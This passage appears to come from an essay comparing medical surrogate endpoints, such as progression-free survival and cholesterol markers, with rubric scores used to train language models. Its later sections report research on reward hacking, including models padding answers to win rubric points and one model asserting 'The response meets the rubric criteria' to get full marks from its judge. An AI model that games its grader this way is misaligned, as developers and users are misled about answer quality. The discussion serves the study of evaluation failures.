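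*High-Density Lipoprotein* argues that side effects alone cannot explain the failure. Under the original theory, lower LDL should have cut deaths by about 25% and higher HDL by about 75%. A side effect would have had to cancel both benefits and then cause the harm seen in the trial. The article adds these percentages together, but risks multiply, which makes the argument stronger. Reductions of 25% and 75% would leave 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.19, of the original risk. To reach the relative risk of 1.25 found for cardiovascular events in the trial, the side effect would have had to multiply the remaining risk more than sixfold.

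It is much more plausible that raising HDL in this way does little for the heart. If so, torcetrapib raised a marker that was not on the causal path to heart disease, and it also did direct harm. A company with only the cholesterol readings would have seen neither problem.

### Rosiglitazone

Unlike torcetrapib, the diabetes drug rosiglitazone reached the market. Ciani, Manyara and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogate endpoints in trials*, recount that the FDA approved it in 1999 and the European regulator in 2000, after short trials showed that it lowered blood glucose. About ten years later, pooled analyses and a large trial called RECORD gave a fuller account of its effects. RECORD followed 4,447 people with type 2 diabetes for six years. Adding rosiglitazone to standard treatment did not reduce their cardiovascular risk, and it increased the number hospitalized for heart failure.

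Rosiglitazone makes the body retain fluid, which strains a weak heart even when the drug controls the patient's glucose well. The evidence on heart attacks was less clear. European regulators suspended the drug in 2010, while the FDA kept it on the US market under restrictions, which it later lifted after a re-examination of the RECORD trial. Blood glucose tests accurately showed that the drug lowered glucose, but they could not have settled these questions because they don't measure effects on the heart.

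Ciani and colleagues also cite a comparison in which estimated benefits were 46% larger in trials whose main endpoint was a surrogate than in trials that used a patient outcome (confidence interval 5% to 104%). The two groups of trials tested different treatments in different patients, so direct effects can't fully explain the difference. Still, someone who treats a surrogate result as a patient outcome is likely to overestimate the benefit on average.

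### Venetoclax and the weight of a death

Multiple myeloma is a cancer of plasma cells. In some patients, the cancer cells depend on BCL-2, a protein that stops them from destroying themselves. Venetoclax blocks that protein. The BELLINI trial enrolled 291 patients whose myeloma had come back or resisted earlier treatment. All of them took two standard drugs, plus either venetoclax (194 patients) or a placebo (97 patients).

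The trial's main measure was progression-free survival, the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies. Venetoclax raised the median from 11.4 to 23.2 months. But after a median follow-up of 28.6 months, 33% of the patients on venetoclax had died, compared with 25% on placebo.

Progression-free survival includes deaths, so it may seem odd that it can improve while more patients die. It can because a death counts for no more than a test result that shows the cancer growing, and growth is far more common. In an invented example with 100 patients in each group:

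| Events in the first year | Standard treatment | With the new drug |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer grows | 50 | 25 |
| Patient dies before the cancer grows | 2 | 8 |
| Total that the measure counts | 52 | 33 |

The total falls by more than a third while deaths before progression quadruple. The measure includes these deaths but gives them too little weight to change the conclusion. With torcetrapib, by contrast, the harm didn't appear in the cholesterol readings at all.

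A drug like this could still be worth taking if slowing the cancer prevented enough later deaths, and there is a hint of that in BELLINI. *Exploring the current molecular landscape and management of multiple myeloma patients* (Diamantidis, Papadaki and Hatjiharissi, 2022) reports that after 45.6 months, 40% of patients on venetoclax and 37% on placebo had died. Between the earlier report and this one, about 14 more patients died in the venetoclax group and about 12 in the placebo group, which was half the size. So the excess deaths seem to have come early. Nine patients on venetoclax and none on placebo died of infections.

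The effect of venetoclax also varied between patients, which the average did not show. In 10% of the venetoclax group and 15% of the placebo group, the cancer cells had an abnormality called t(11;14), in which chromosomes 11 and 14 swap material. This abnormality often occurs with high levels of BCL-2. Patients who had it went a median of 36.8 months without progression on venetoclax and 9.3 months on placebo. Most of the deaths occurred among patients who had low BCL-2 and lacked the abnormality.

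The t(11;14) group, with only about 35 people, was too small to show whether venetoclax prolongs life. Their death rate was 39% lower on venetoclax, but the confidence interval ran from an 84% reduction to more than a doubling. A later trial, CANOVA, enrolled only patients with t(11;14) and compared venetoclax with another active drug. AbbVie, which sells venetoclax, announced in 2023 that the trial's gain in progression-free survival had not reached statistical significance.

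### Benefits that the marker misses

Chronic granulomatous disease is an inherited disorder in which white blood cells swallow bacteria but kill them poorly, because they make too little superoxide, a reactive form of oxygen. Early experiments suggested that interferon gamma, an immune signalling protein, could partly restore superoxide production, so superoxide was the natural marker for a trial.

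In 1991 the International Chronic Granulomatous Disease Cooperative Study Group reported a trial that counted infections rather than measuring success by superoxide production. Of 63 patients on interferon gamma, 14 had a serious infection, compared with 30 of 65 on placebo. Superoxide production barely changed in the patients on interferon gamma. The drug presumably worked by some other route, and a trial with superoxide production as its endpoint would have missed this benefit.

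A rubric's author can make the same mistake. Suppose a user mentions starting an antibiotic three days ago and asks which cream to use on an itchy rash. The rubric, written from a reference answer, gives one point each for naming a mild steroid cream, explaining how often to apply it and saying when to see a doctor. One of the model's answers advises calling the prescriber today because of the antibiotic. It may be the best answer in its group of 16, but it earns only one of the three points.

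When a rubric gives a useful answer a low score, training makes similar answers rarer. A drug company that shelves a useful compound can go back to it years later, but once a model has stopped producing a kind of answer, graders no longer see examples that might make them reconsider the rubric.

### The same answers judged with and without the rubric

The best evidence on what rubrics leave out comes from *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Anas Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI, May 2026). A rising score can mislead because the judge credits criteria that the answer doesn't meet, or because the rubric omits something important. Mahmoud and colleagues designed their experiments to distinguish these two causes.

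The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on 12,519 medical prompts and 19,806 scientific ones, once with a weak judge and once with a strong judge in each subject. Each prompt had its own rubric from RubricHub, a collection generated by language models. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded answers afterwards but played no part in the training.

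To look for omissions in the rubrics, the researchers had the panel compare the model's answers to 500 prompts before and after the medical training run with the strong judge. Using the rubrics, the panel preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts. When it instead rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities, without the rubrics, it preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4%.

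| Average rating without the rubric (1 to 7) | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Since the same three models judged the same answers both times, the reversal must come from what the researchers asked them to look at. Leaving out ties, the panel preferred the trained model's answer when it used the rubric and the untrained model's answer when it didn't on 304 of 432 prompts. It did the opposite on 8. That low count is not good evidence that rubrics rarely fail to credit good answers, because training had already favoured answers that score well on a rubric, and the comparison can't show how many good answers lost out during training.

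### Why the answers got worse

Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to classify the 12,956 criteria in the 500 rubrics. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms, a disclaimer or a clear layout, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that reward the absence of something, such as an error or an invented detail, carried 8.6%. The imbalance is understandable, because a rubric's author can list the facts that belong in an answer but not every way the answer could go wrong.

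After training, the model's answers met 42.5% of the presence criteria by weight, up from 27.6%, and 49.6% of the absence criteria, down from 51.6%. The answers also grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. The gain on presence criteria was worth about 13.4 points out of 100 (0.902 × 14.9). If the trained model had failed every absence criterion that it used to meet, it would have lost only 4.4 points (0.086 × 51.6) and still finished 9 points ahead. The score counted errors, as progression-free survival in BELLINI counted deaths, but gave them too little weight to offset the gain.

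The share of disclaimer criteria that the answers met rose from 25.6% to 60.4%, the largest gain of any criterion type, but the panel's safety rating fell slightly.

The trained model's loss of factual correctness seems to come mainly from making more claims. For a given prompt, answers that met more presence criteria contained more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20), but the share of claims that were incorrect was unrelated to the presence criteria (−0.01). The extra mistakes are bad for a patient who acts on one, but they aren't evidence that training damaged the model's knowledge.

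The judges without the rubric were instructed to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. This is a sensible standard for medical advice, but it works against the kind of answer the training had produced. With more neutral instructions, the untrained model's 78.4% result might have been lower.

HealthBench is a useful comparison because absence criteria carry 22.5% of the weight in its physician-written rubrics. The disagreement was smaller when Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the analysis there. The model's HealthBench score rose from 0.21 to 0.31, but judges without the rubric still preferred the untrained model on 57% of prompts, excluding ties, and the overall rating fell by 0.24 points, compared with 1.02 in the first analysis. This suggests that even physicians' rubrics miss something, although elsewhere the paper treats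 rising HealthBench scores as a sign that training with the strong judge improved the model.

These results fit the idea that lopsided rubrics cause the damage, but they don't prove it, because HealthBench also differs from RubricHub in its prompts and authors. Nobody has yet trained the same model on the same prompts with different rubric weights, which Mahmoud and colleagues name as a next step. They trained each configuration only once. They used models of 14 and 32 billion parameters only to study judge errors, so they observed the reversal only in a 7-billion-parameter model. A more capable model would probably have more true things to say in 5,800 characters.

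The larger gap is that no person rated the answers overall. The panel agreed with medical and scientific experts on individual criteria about as well as experts agree with one another, but rating a whole answer is a different task. Doctors or patients might have given less weight to length than the panel did, or more weight to errors.

### Survival as a safety check

Cancer regulators have responded to cases like BELLINI. The FDA's draft guidance *Approaches to Assessment of Overall Survival in Oncology Clinical Trials* (August 2025) recommends that every randomised cancer trial assess overall survival, the time from randomisation to death from any cause. The agency prefers survival as the main endpoint where feasible. Where patients live too long for that, a company can still use progression-free survival as the main endpoint, but should plan in advance to check whether the drug shortens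 lives. The FDA's list of *Oncology Center of Excellence Guidance Documents* still showed the guidance as a draft in July 2026, and even a final version would not bind companies.

The draft asks companies to choose a threshold for harm before they see any results. A typical measure is the hazard ratio, the death rate on the drug divided by the death rate on the control. Suppose a company sets the threshold at 1.3 and wants a 95% confidence interval that lies wholly below it. With equal groups, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is about 2/√*D*, where *D* is the total number of deaths. Even if the observed death rates turn out identical, the company needs

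$$1.96 \times \frac{2}{\sqrt{D}} < \ln 1.3, \quad\text{so}\quad D > 223$$

The later report on BELLINI recorded 114 deaths. The trial assigned two patients to venetoclax for each one on placebo. The FDA's draft guidance now advises companies to consider carefully before using this design, because it makes the comparison of survival less precise. The draft also recommends that a committee independent of the people running the trial review interim data early enough to protect patients from a harmful drug.

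The FDA wants the main analysis to count deaths from all causes, including those that seem unrelated to the drug, because a trial can then catch a direct effect that nobody predicted. ILLUMINATE's investigators didn't need to know about aldosterone to see that more people were dying. Under the draft, a company can't use a good result in a subgroup such as t(11;14) to make up for a trial's overall failure, but a bad subgroup result can be reason enough to investigate or stop.

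Bishal Gyawali, a cancer researcher at Queen's University in Canada, objects that treating overall survival as a safety endpoint is too weak a test. In a post that OncoDaily's *Draft Guidance on Overall Survival Assessment in Oncology Trials* reproduces, he points out that a safety endpoint requires only that survival not get worse, while an efficacy endpoint requires that it improve. A drug that delays progression without extending life would pass the safety check. Whether patients should get it then depends on whether the delay is valuable in itself.

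### Repairing the rubric or checking without it

The most direct remedy for AI developers is to add criteria that penalize errors and padding. HealthBench's milder results give this some support. The calculation above suggests that the weights need as much attention as the wording, because a model loses little by failing criteria worth 8.6% of the score.

In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for the missing criteria before training starts. One language model writes a bad answer that still meets every criterion in the rubric. Asked for the capital of France, it might correctly name Paris but place it in Asia. A second model confirms that the defect is real and serious. A third rewrites the rubric so that the bad answer loses points, and a fourth checks that the rewrite has kept the valid criteria. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds.

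Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. The repaired rubrics picked the better answer 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 74.0% for the best rival method and 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one go. The number of criteria hardly grew. The researchers also trained three small models on rubrics from five methods. The repaired rubrics gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures, including all those that adjust for length or style. The adjustment for length matters because Mahmoud and colleagues' model had gained its points by writing more.

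One experiment by Yang and colleagues is relevant to the interferon problem. When the attacking model only described possible defects, without writing an answer that had them, average accuracy fell to 71.7%. On one set of difficult chat questions, it fell to 69.1%, below the 74.7% of the unrepaired rubrics. They suspect that repairs for imaginary defects penalise valid answers. A developer who adds prohibitions freely may therefore catch more bad answers but also penalise more valid ones. Confirming each defect on a real example helps, but the method finds only defects that one model can think of and another can recognise. GPT-4.1 judged the trained models, so the reported gains are improvements in its ratings.

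A developer can also keep a judge without a rubric out of training and consult it afterwards, as Mahmoud and colleagues did. This is the closest equivalent to the FDA's safety check, because neither an overall judgement nor a count of all deaths depends on someone having listed the possible harms. It also costs far less than running a trial long enough to count deaths. With 500 prompts, the margin of error on the share of answers the judge prefers is about 4 percentage points. A developer could decide in advance to reject any training run after which the judge prefers the old model on more than 55% of prompts, a limit the medical run would have far exceeded.

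Counting deaths measures a patient outcome directly, whereas the reserve judge's score is another surrogate, so the two checks are not equivalent. The reserve judge may miss some of the same problems as the judge used in training, and its score would not show that users had misread a correct dose. Gyawali's objection applies too, because a run that leaves answers no better than before would pass. Developers also have to avoid using the reserve judge to choose between training runs, because releasing the highest-scoring of twenty starts to select for that judge's mistakes as well.

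## Errors in reading the measure

A good marker can still mislead if people misread it. A date of death is hard to dispute, but progression-free survival depends on someone judging from scans whether a tumour has grown. A rubric score similarly depends on the judge's verdicts, and if those are wrong, the score is misleading even when the rubric covers everything important.

### Who reads the scans

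Under the usual rules, known as RECIST, a doctor picks several tumours to follow and adds up their diameters. The cancer has progressed if the total rises at least 20% (and at least 5 mm) above its lowest value, or if a new tumour appears. If the lowest total was 50 mm, progression starts at 60 mm, so two careful readers who measure 59 mm and 60 mm on the same scan can reach different conclusions about whether the cancer has progressed.

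Doctors at the hospital treating the patient usually read the scans first. In an open-label trial, they know which drug the patient is taking. They might call a borderline scan "stable" because they hope the new drug works, or "progressed" because they want to move a patient off the old one. Many trials therefore also send the scans to outside reviewers who don't know the treatment, an arrangement called blinded independent central review. This may still be needed in a double-blind trial, which hides the treatment from patients and their doctors too. *Local Investigators Significantly Overestimate Overall Response Rates*, a literature review, points out that side effects can reveal who is taking the drug.

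Many trials have neither safeguard. *Patient, Physician, and Assessor Blinding in Phase III Randomized Trials in Oncology* (2025) covers 237 late-stage trials with progression-free survival as the main endpoint. Of these, 105 were double-blind, 111 used blinded central review and 39 did both. The remaining 60, a quarter of the total, reported neither.

The resulting bias seems to be small on average. *Blinded independent central review of progression in cancer clinical trials*, a meta-analysis of 27 late-stage randomised trials, found a correlation of 0.947 between the treatment effects measured by local doctors and those measured by central reviewers. This doesn't rule out bias, because the correlation would be just as high if local doctors exaggerated every drug's benefit by the same proportion. The working group behind the analysis also had sponsorship from the drug industry, which pays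 for central review. But *Survival Assessment by Central Review vs. Local Investigator in Metastatic Melanoma* (2026) compared the two kinds of reading in 12 trials with 4,915 patients and also found small differences that rarely changed a trial's conclusion.

Dello Russo and Navarra (2022) found that local doctors tend to overestimate response rates (the share of patients whose tumours shrink by a set amount) in mid-stage trials, but found no significant bias in progression-free survival. A likely reason is that many mid-stage trials have no control group. If doctors read everyone's scans too optimistically, comparing two groups removes much of the error, but a single group's response rate keeps all of it.

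Errors in judging progression can cancel when they are about equally common in both arms of a trial, so two readers can disagree about many patients and still agree about the drug. In the ICON6 trial in ovarian cancer, according to *Impact of retrospective data verification to prepare the ICON6 trial*, central reviewers rejected the local finding of progression for 8 patients (7%) in one arm and 13 (8%) in the other. The evidence that the drug delayed progression weakened slightly but remained very strong. Likewise, in the meta-analysis of 27 trials, the gap between local and central estimates depended on how much the rate of disagreement differed between the arms.

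Central reviewers can also misjudge progression. The hospital generally stops the trial's scans once a local doctor sees progression. If the central reviewers disagree with the doctor, they never learn when the tumour grew, and this missing information can distort their estimate.

### Why errors that differ between systems are dangerous

Schultzberg works out the same problem for AI judges. A judge's sensitivity is the share of good answers that it passes, and its specificity is the share of bad answers that it fails. Let *p* be the share of the new system's answers that are good. Then

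$$\text{measured gain} = (Se + Sp - 1)\times\text{true gain} + \Delta Se \times p - \Delta Sp \times (1-p)$$

*Se* and *Sp* are the judge's sensitivity and specificity on the old system's answers, and Δ*Se* and Δ*Sp* are how much each changes on the new system's answers. If the judge is equally accurate on both systems, the last two terms are zero, and its mistakes only shrink the measured gain. Random variation in individual verdicts also makes the result less precise, but it averages out over more test cases.

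In Schultzberg's example, the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. The new system raises the share of good answers from 63% to 65%, a true gain of 2.0 percentage points. For 10,000 answers from each system, the expected counts are:

| | Good answers | Good answers passed | Bad answers | Bad answers passed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 6,300 | 5,670 | 3,700 | 185 | 58.55% |
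| New system, judge equally accurate | 6,500 | 5,850 | 3,500 | 175 | 60.25% |
| New system, judge 3 points less sensitive | 6,500 | 5,655 | 3,500 | 175 | 58.30% |

If the judge is equally accurate on both systems, the measured gain is 1.7 points, which is smaller than the true gain but in the right direction. If the judge misses slightly more of the new system's good answers, perhaps because their style is unfamiliar, the measured gain becomes −0.25 points. A drop in sensitivity of about 2.6 points would reduce the measured gain to zero.

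More test cases don't fix this error. Going from 1,000 answers per system to a million cuts the margin of error from about 4.3 points to about 0.14. A sensible team that would have concluded very little from the smaller sample would then be very confident that the new system is worse.

A judge that is equally inaccurate on both systems causes less trouble, but it can still hide real gains. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) tested a small judge, Qwen2.5-7B, on 493 pairs of medical answers. Another model wrote one answer in each pair to meet a criterion and the other to violate it. The judge passed the first and failed the second in only 37.7% of pairs. Some pairs may have been badly written, but if all were written as intended, *Se* + *Sp* − 1 is at most 0.38 for this judge. A true gain of 2.0 points would then appear as 0.75 or less.

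### How training finds a judge's mistakes

In a cancer trial, the radiologist's errors may happen to differ between the arms, but the drug doesn't adapt to the radiologist the way a model adapts to its judge in reinforcement learning. If the judge wrongly credits one of 16 answers to a prompt, that answer can outscore the others, and training makes similar answers more common. The judge then makes more mistakes in favour of the trained model than of the original.

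Suppose a model's answers meet 40% of the criteria both before and after training, and the judge passes 90% of the criteria they meet. If training raises the share of unmet criteria that the judge wrongly passes from 10% to 30%, the score rises from 42% to 54% even though the answers are no better.

Mahmoud and colleagues measured this effect in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They compared a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, using their panel of three frontier models as the reference. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria the training judge had newly credited and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

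| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| New credits that the panel rejected, medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21% |
| New credits that the panel rejected, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28% |

Under the weak judge, the training score kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. Larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same pattern in medicine. Their share of rejected credits also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, so using a more capable model did not prevent the problem.

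Random mistakes probably account for some of the rejected credits. When the judge mistakenly passes the model on a criterion the model had previously failed, that counts as a new credit. Once real improvement slows, these mistakes make up a larger share of new credits, even if training isn't exploiting anything. The gap between the two scores is better evidence of exploitation, because random mistakes would not keep raising the weak judge's score.

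HealthBench, with GPT-4.1 as the grader, gave a further check on the medical runs. The model trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing a quarter of its gain. The model trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to that.

The wrong credits fell into three groups of similar size. The examples here are invented for the earlier question about sodium bicarbonate:

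- **Partial answers (36.0%).** The criterion asks for the dose and the reason for starting low, and the judge passes an answer that gives only the dose.
- **Unstated content (34.6%).** The criterion asks for a warning about rapid correction. The answer only recommends going slowly, and the judge infers the warning.
- **Loose matches (29.4%).** The criterion asks about the risk of low potassium, and the judge accepts a general remark about checking the patient's blood.

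The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportion of each type was nearly the same. Mahmoud and colleagues take this to suggest that the mistakes come from the task of checking rubrics rather than from one model's particular weaknesses. Language models sorted the mistakes into types, so the exact percentages matter less than the similarity between the two judges.

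The two judges were closer when the researchers compared them with human experts. On a scale that averages accuracy on met and unmet criteria (macro-F1, where 100 is perfect), the weak judge scored 76.3 in medicine and the strong one 80.2. It would have been hard to predict from this gap of about four points how differently training would go. The panel members scored between 79.7 and 80.9 on the same test, about the same as the strong judge. So when the panel rejects a credit the strong judge gave, the panel may be wrong, and the 15–21% could overstate the strong judge's errors. Panel error is a less likely explanation for the weak judge's results.

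### Answers that claim to meet the rubric

A model can also gain points by telling the judge that its answer is good. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained small models on science questions in two ways. In the first, the small model learned to imitate example answers that a larger model had written with access to the rubric, then went through reinforcement learning with Qwen3-32B as the judge. In the second, the larger model guided the small model's own answers word by word before the same reinforcement learning.

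After 600 steps, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of the first model's answers for describing their own correctness, structure or compliance, compared with 1.7% of the second's. On a question that required a derivation in statistical physics, the first model's answer stated that it had presented the derivation and was at least 7,000 words long, and added, "The response meets the rubric criteria." The judge gave this answer full marks and gave the second model's answer, which contained actual formulas, a score of 0.648.

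Wang and colleagues then had the same judge regrade the flagged answers, telling it not to give credit for such claims alone. The first model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, while the second's went from 0.894 to 0.889. The judge could recognise many of the empty claims once told to look for them, but the researchers gave it that instruction only after they had noticed the problem. In a separate run without an instruction to maximise the score, training the larger model produced outlines that earned credit without the required content.

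Wang and colleagues suggest that some of the example answers contained both real content and claims of compliance, and that reinforcement learning amplified the claims because they were enough to convince the judge. If so, developers should check the example answers before training as well as the model's final answers. Cancer trials have no close equivalent, because a tumour scan contains no claims that could persuade the person reading it.

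### Judges that favour their own answers

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether language models judge their own answers more leniently. They used programming problems in which each criterion was a test that the code either passed or failed, so the correct verdict was known. GPT-5 wrongly passed its own failures about 20 times as often as those of unrelated models. The ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and one large Qwen model showed no significant preference.

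The figure for GPT-5 sounds worse than it is, because GPT-5 judged 97% of the criteria correctly and a ratio of rare mistakes can be very large. A strong programmer's errors may also be harder to spot. When Pombal and colleagues compared only answers of similar difficulty, the ratio fell to zero in the easiest of the four groups and to between 7 and 15 in the other three. Difficulty explains part of the preference but probably not all of it.

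On HealthBench, where the reference was a majority vote of five judges, GPT-5 gave its own answers about 4 extra points out of 100, after adjusting for its general leniency. A small Gemma model gave its own answers nearly 11 extra points, while the Llama models showed no clear preference for theirs. The bias was stronger for criteria that penalise a fault, which is a problem because adding such criteria is the obvious fix for rubrics that mostly reward content.

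Self-preference matters most when a company compares models from different developers. If it replaces a GPT model with a Claude model and keeps a GPT judge, the judge's accuracy may differ between the two, which is the dangerous case in Schultzberg's formula. Much of the bias should cancel if both models come from the same family. For example, Wang and colleagues used a Qwen judge, but the models they compared on the science questions were all Qwen models, so family preference is unlikely to explain the difference.

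### Agreement among judges and agreement with people

When judges disagree about a criterion, its wording may be unclear, so rewriting it seems sensible. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested this in October with five judges from three companies. They found the clauses that caused the most disagreement and had one of the judges, Claude Opus 5.5, rewrite them without seeing any human ratings.

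On a set of news summaries, the rewriting raised agreement among the judges from 0.577 to 0.646, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Their agreement with human experts changed by −0.007, with a confidence interval from −0.037 to 0.021, so the results showed no sign that the judges had become more accurate.

As a control, Han and Kim rewrote an equal number of other clauses. This barely affected agreement among the judges. On all three datasets, the judges agreed with people slightly more than they did after the targeted rewriting, though chance could explain the differences. Han and Kim's explanation is that an ambiguous clause has several possible readings, and a model without human ratings has no information about which one the human raters used. Its rewrite may lead every judge to adopt the same wrong reading.

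The medical results, from HealthBench, are less informative because the rewriting changed only 5 of 34 criteria, which covered 15% of the test cases. It had no detectable effect on agreement among the judges or with physicians. The study can't rule out a small improvement on either HealthBench or the news summaries.

A judge's consistency can mislead, because the judge may also miss changes that matter. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested seven judges on edited scientific claims. Some edits changed only the style, while others made the claim go further than its evidence, and people confirmed the effect of the edits. The judges correctly kept their verdicts after 94.5% of the style edits, but changed them after only 31.9% of those that overstated the evidence. They were especially likely to miss edits that made a claim more certain, for instance by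 removing a hedge, and medical advice often depends on hedges.

### Medicine's safeguards applied to AI judges

A developer can try to blind the judge by leaving the model's name out of the instructions. This is easy and worth doing, but the style of an answer may still identify the model, much as side effects can reveal which drug a patient is taking. Pombal and colleagues found that judges with a stronger preference for their own answers also tended to be better at recognising them.

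The closest counterpart to central review is a panel of judges from several model families that is not used in training. In tests by Pombal and colleagues, a panel of judges from five families reduced self-preference without eliminating it. Including accurate judges helped more than including varied ones. But a panel can't correct a mistake that most of its members share. Mahmoud and colleagues' two judges made similar errors, which suggests that shared mistakes are common.

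Cancer researchers have also looked for ways to avoid reviewing every scan. *Model free audit methodology for bias evaluation of tumour progression in oncology* discusses having central reviewers read a sample of patients' scans first, and the rest only if the bias passes a threshold set in advance. An AI developer could similarly have a panel regrade a few hundred answers at regular points in training. The difference between the judge's error rates on the old and new models matters most, since a constant error rate does much less harm.

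For their final comparison, Wang and colleagues required a separate judge, GPT-4o-mini, to quote the passage that met each content criterion, and they checked that the quotation appeared in the answer. This method has no exact medical counterpart. It works well against empty claims and unstated content, because the judge has nothing suitable to quote, but less well against partial answers, because the judge can quote the half that is present. Splitting criteria that have several parts into separate ones would probably help more with partial answers.

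Calibration means having people label a sample of answers and comparing their verdicts with the judge's. Schultzberg recommends labelling answers from both systems, so that the team can estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity separately for each system and correct the measured gain. If the team knows only that the judge's accuracy differs by at most 3 points between the systems, the true gain behind the measured −0.25 in the example could be anywhere from −3.8 to +3.2 points.

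A few hundred calibration labels can reveal a badly biased judge, but confirming a small improvement takes many more. Estimating the difference in sensitivity to within 3 points takes about 870 good answers from each system, which means labelling roughly 1,350 answers per system if about two thirds are good. Even then, uncertainty about sensitivity alone leaves a margin of about 2.3 points on the corrected gain, which is larger than the 2.0 points the team hoped to detect.

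A developer who relies on calibration has to keep collecting new labels during training because the model's answers keep changing. The labels are especially needed for the answers whose scores have risen most. The weak judge's 82.9% agreement in medicine was measured on answers that the model wrote before training, and it was a poor guide to the judge's accuracy on the answers that training later produced.

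## Testing a surrogate across many trials

Even if a judge never misread an answer, we still wouldn't know whether higher scores lead to better results for the people who use the answers. Doctors have the same problem with markers they can measure accurately, and statisticians approach it by comparing many trials. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual method, which tests a marker at two levels.

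The individual-level test examines whether patients with better markers also do better, and it can use any large group of patients, whether or not they took part in a trial. The trial-level test needs several randomised trials that measured both the marker and the outcome. Statisticians plot each trial as one point on a graph, with the treatment's effect on the marker along one axis and its effect on the outcome along the other. If the points lie close to a sloping line, the trial-level R² is near 1, and researchers can use the line to predict a new treatment's effect on the outcome from its effect on the marker. A single trial supplies only one point, so it can't establish the line however many patients it enrols.

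### Two markers in breast cancer

Some patients with operable breast cancer take drugs before surgery to shrink the tumour. If a pathologist then finds no invasive cancer in the removed tissue, the patient has had a pathological complete response. Buyse and colleagues discuss an analysis by Cortazar and colleagues that pooled 12 trials of such drugs. Patients with a complete response had 0.44 times the rate of relapse, progression or death of the other patients. But knowing that a drug produced more complete responses than its comparator was almost no help in predicting whether it also prevented more relapses and deaths.

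The other marker is disease-free survival, the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies. Buyse and co-authors tested it in trials of trastuzumab, a drug that patients take after surgery if their tumours have high levels of HER2, a growth-promoting protein. The marker passed at both levels in these trials.

| | Complete response before surgery | Disease-free survival with anti-HER2 treatment |
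|---|---|---|
| Trials (patients) | 12 (11,955) | 8 (21,480) |
| Outcome | Event-free survival | Overall survival |
| Individual-level association | Hazard ratio 0.44 (0.39 to 0.51) | Correlation 0.90 (0.89 to 0.90) |
| Trial-level R² | 0.03 (0 to 0.25) | 0.85 (0.67 to 1.00) |

The second marker, disease-free survival, saves a lot of time. In these trials it took about 6 years for 20% of patients to relapse or die, and about 13 years for 20% to die. Some of the agreement between disease-free survival and overall survival is built in, because both count deaths. The R² of 0.85 also leaves out one trial that didn't fit. And these trials all tested similar treatment, whereas the 12 trials of treatment before surgery compared very different drugs in patients with different types of breast cancer.

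A marker can predict well which patients will do badly but poorly which drugs will help. One reason is that a drug can affect the outcome directly, without acting through the marker. Another is that patients with milder tumours tend to do well on both the marker and the outcome, whatever the drug does.

A third reason, which Buyse and colleagues consider the most important, is that doctors act on the marker. Suppose that 10% of patients with a complete response relapse, compared with 30% of the rest. Drug A gives 40% of patients a complete response and drug B gives 20%, so 22% relapse on A and 26% on B. Then suppose doctors give everyone without a complete response a stronger drug after surgery, which halves their risk to 15%. Relapses fall to 13% on A and 14% on B. The marker is as informative about each drug's effect on the tumour as before, but the difference in relapses has shrunk from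 four percentage points to one. A company that passes its AI agent's low-scoring replies to a human would weaken the relation between score and outcome in the same way.

Noise may also explain part of the weak result. Suppose a drug raises the share of patients with a complete response from 20% to 30%, and each extra response cuts that patient's event rate by 56%. The average event rate then falls by only about 6%. A trial with 300 events can measure the ratio of event rates between its two arms only to within 20 to 25%, so chance would move the points on the graph much more than the drugs would.

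Critics of the pooled analysis also objected that it had only 12 trials and mixed different types of tumour, and some argued that the individual-level association was enough to accept the marker. Buyse and colleagues are right to reject that conclusion, because the pooled analysis's limitations don't make the individual-level association sufficient. Nobody seems to have shown that complete response works as a surrogate across treatments, and the FDA accepts it only for accelerated approval.

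### HIV viral load

HIV infects and destroys CD4 cells, a type of white blood cell, until the patient can no longer fight infections. Viral load is the amount of the virus's genetic material in the blood. For years the FDA gave HIV drugs accelerated approval based on viral load or CD4 counts, but full approval required trials that counted deaths and AIDS-related illness. The FDA's *Antiretroviral Drugs Using Plasma HIV RNA Measurements* (2002) explains why this policy changed.

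Researchers from drug companies, universities and the government pooled data from multiple trials with more than 5,000 patients. Patients whose viral load fell early in treatment were less likely to become ill or die. This held across different CD4 counts, starting viral loads, treatment histories and drug combinations. In *The use of plasma HIV RNA as a study endpoint*, Murray, Elashoff and colleagues (1999) found lower risk even with a roughly threefold fall, about the smallest change the test could distinguish from its own variation. Larger and longer-lasting falls went with even lower risk.

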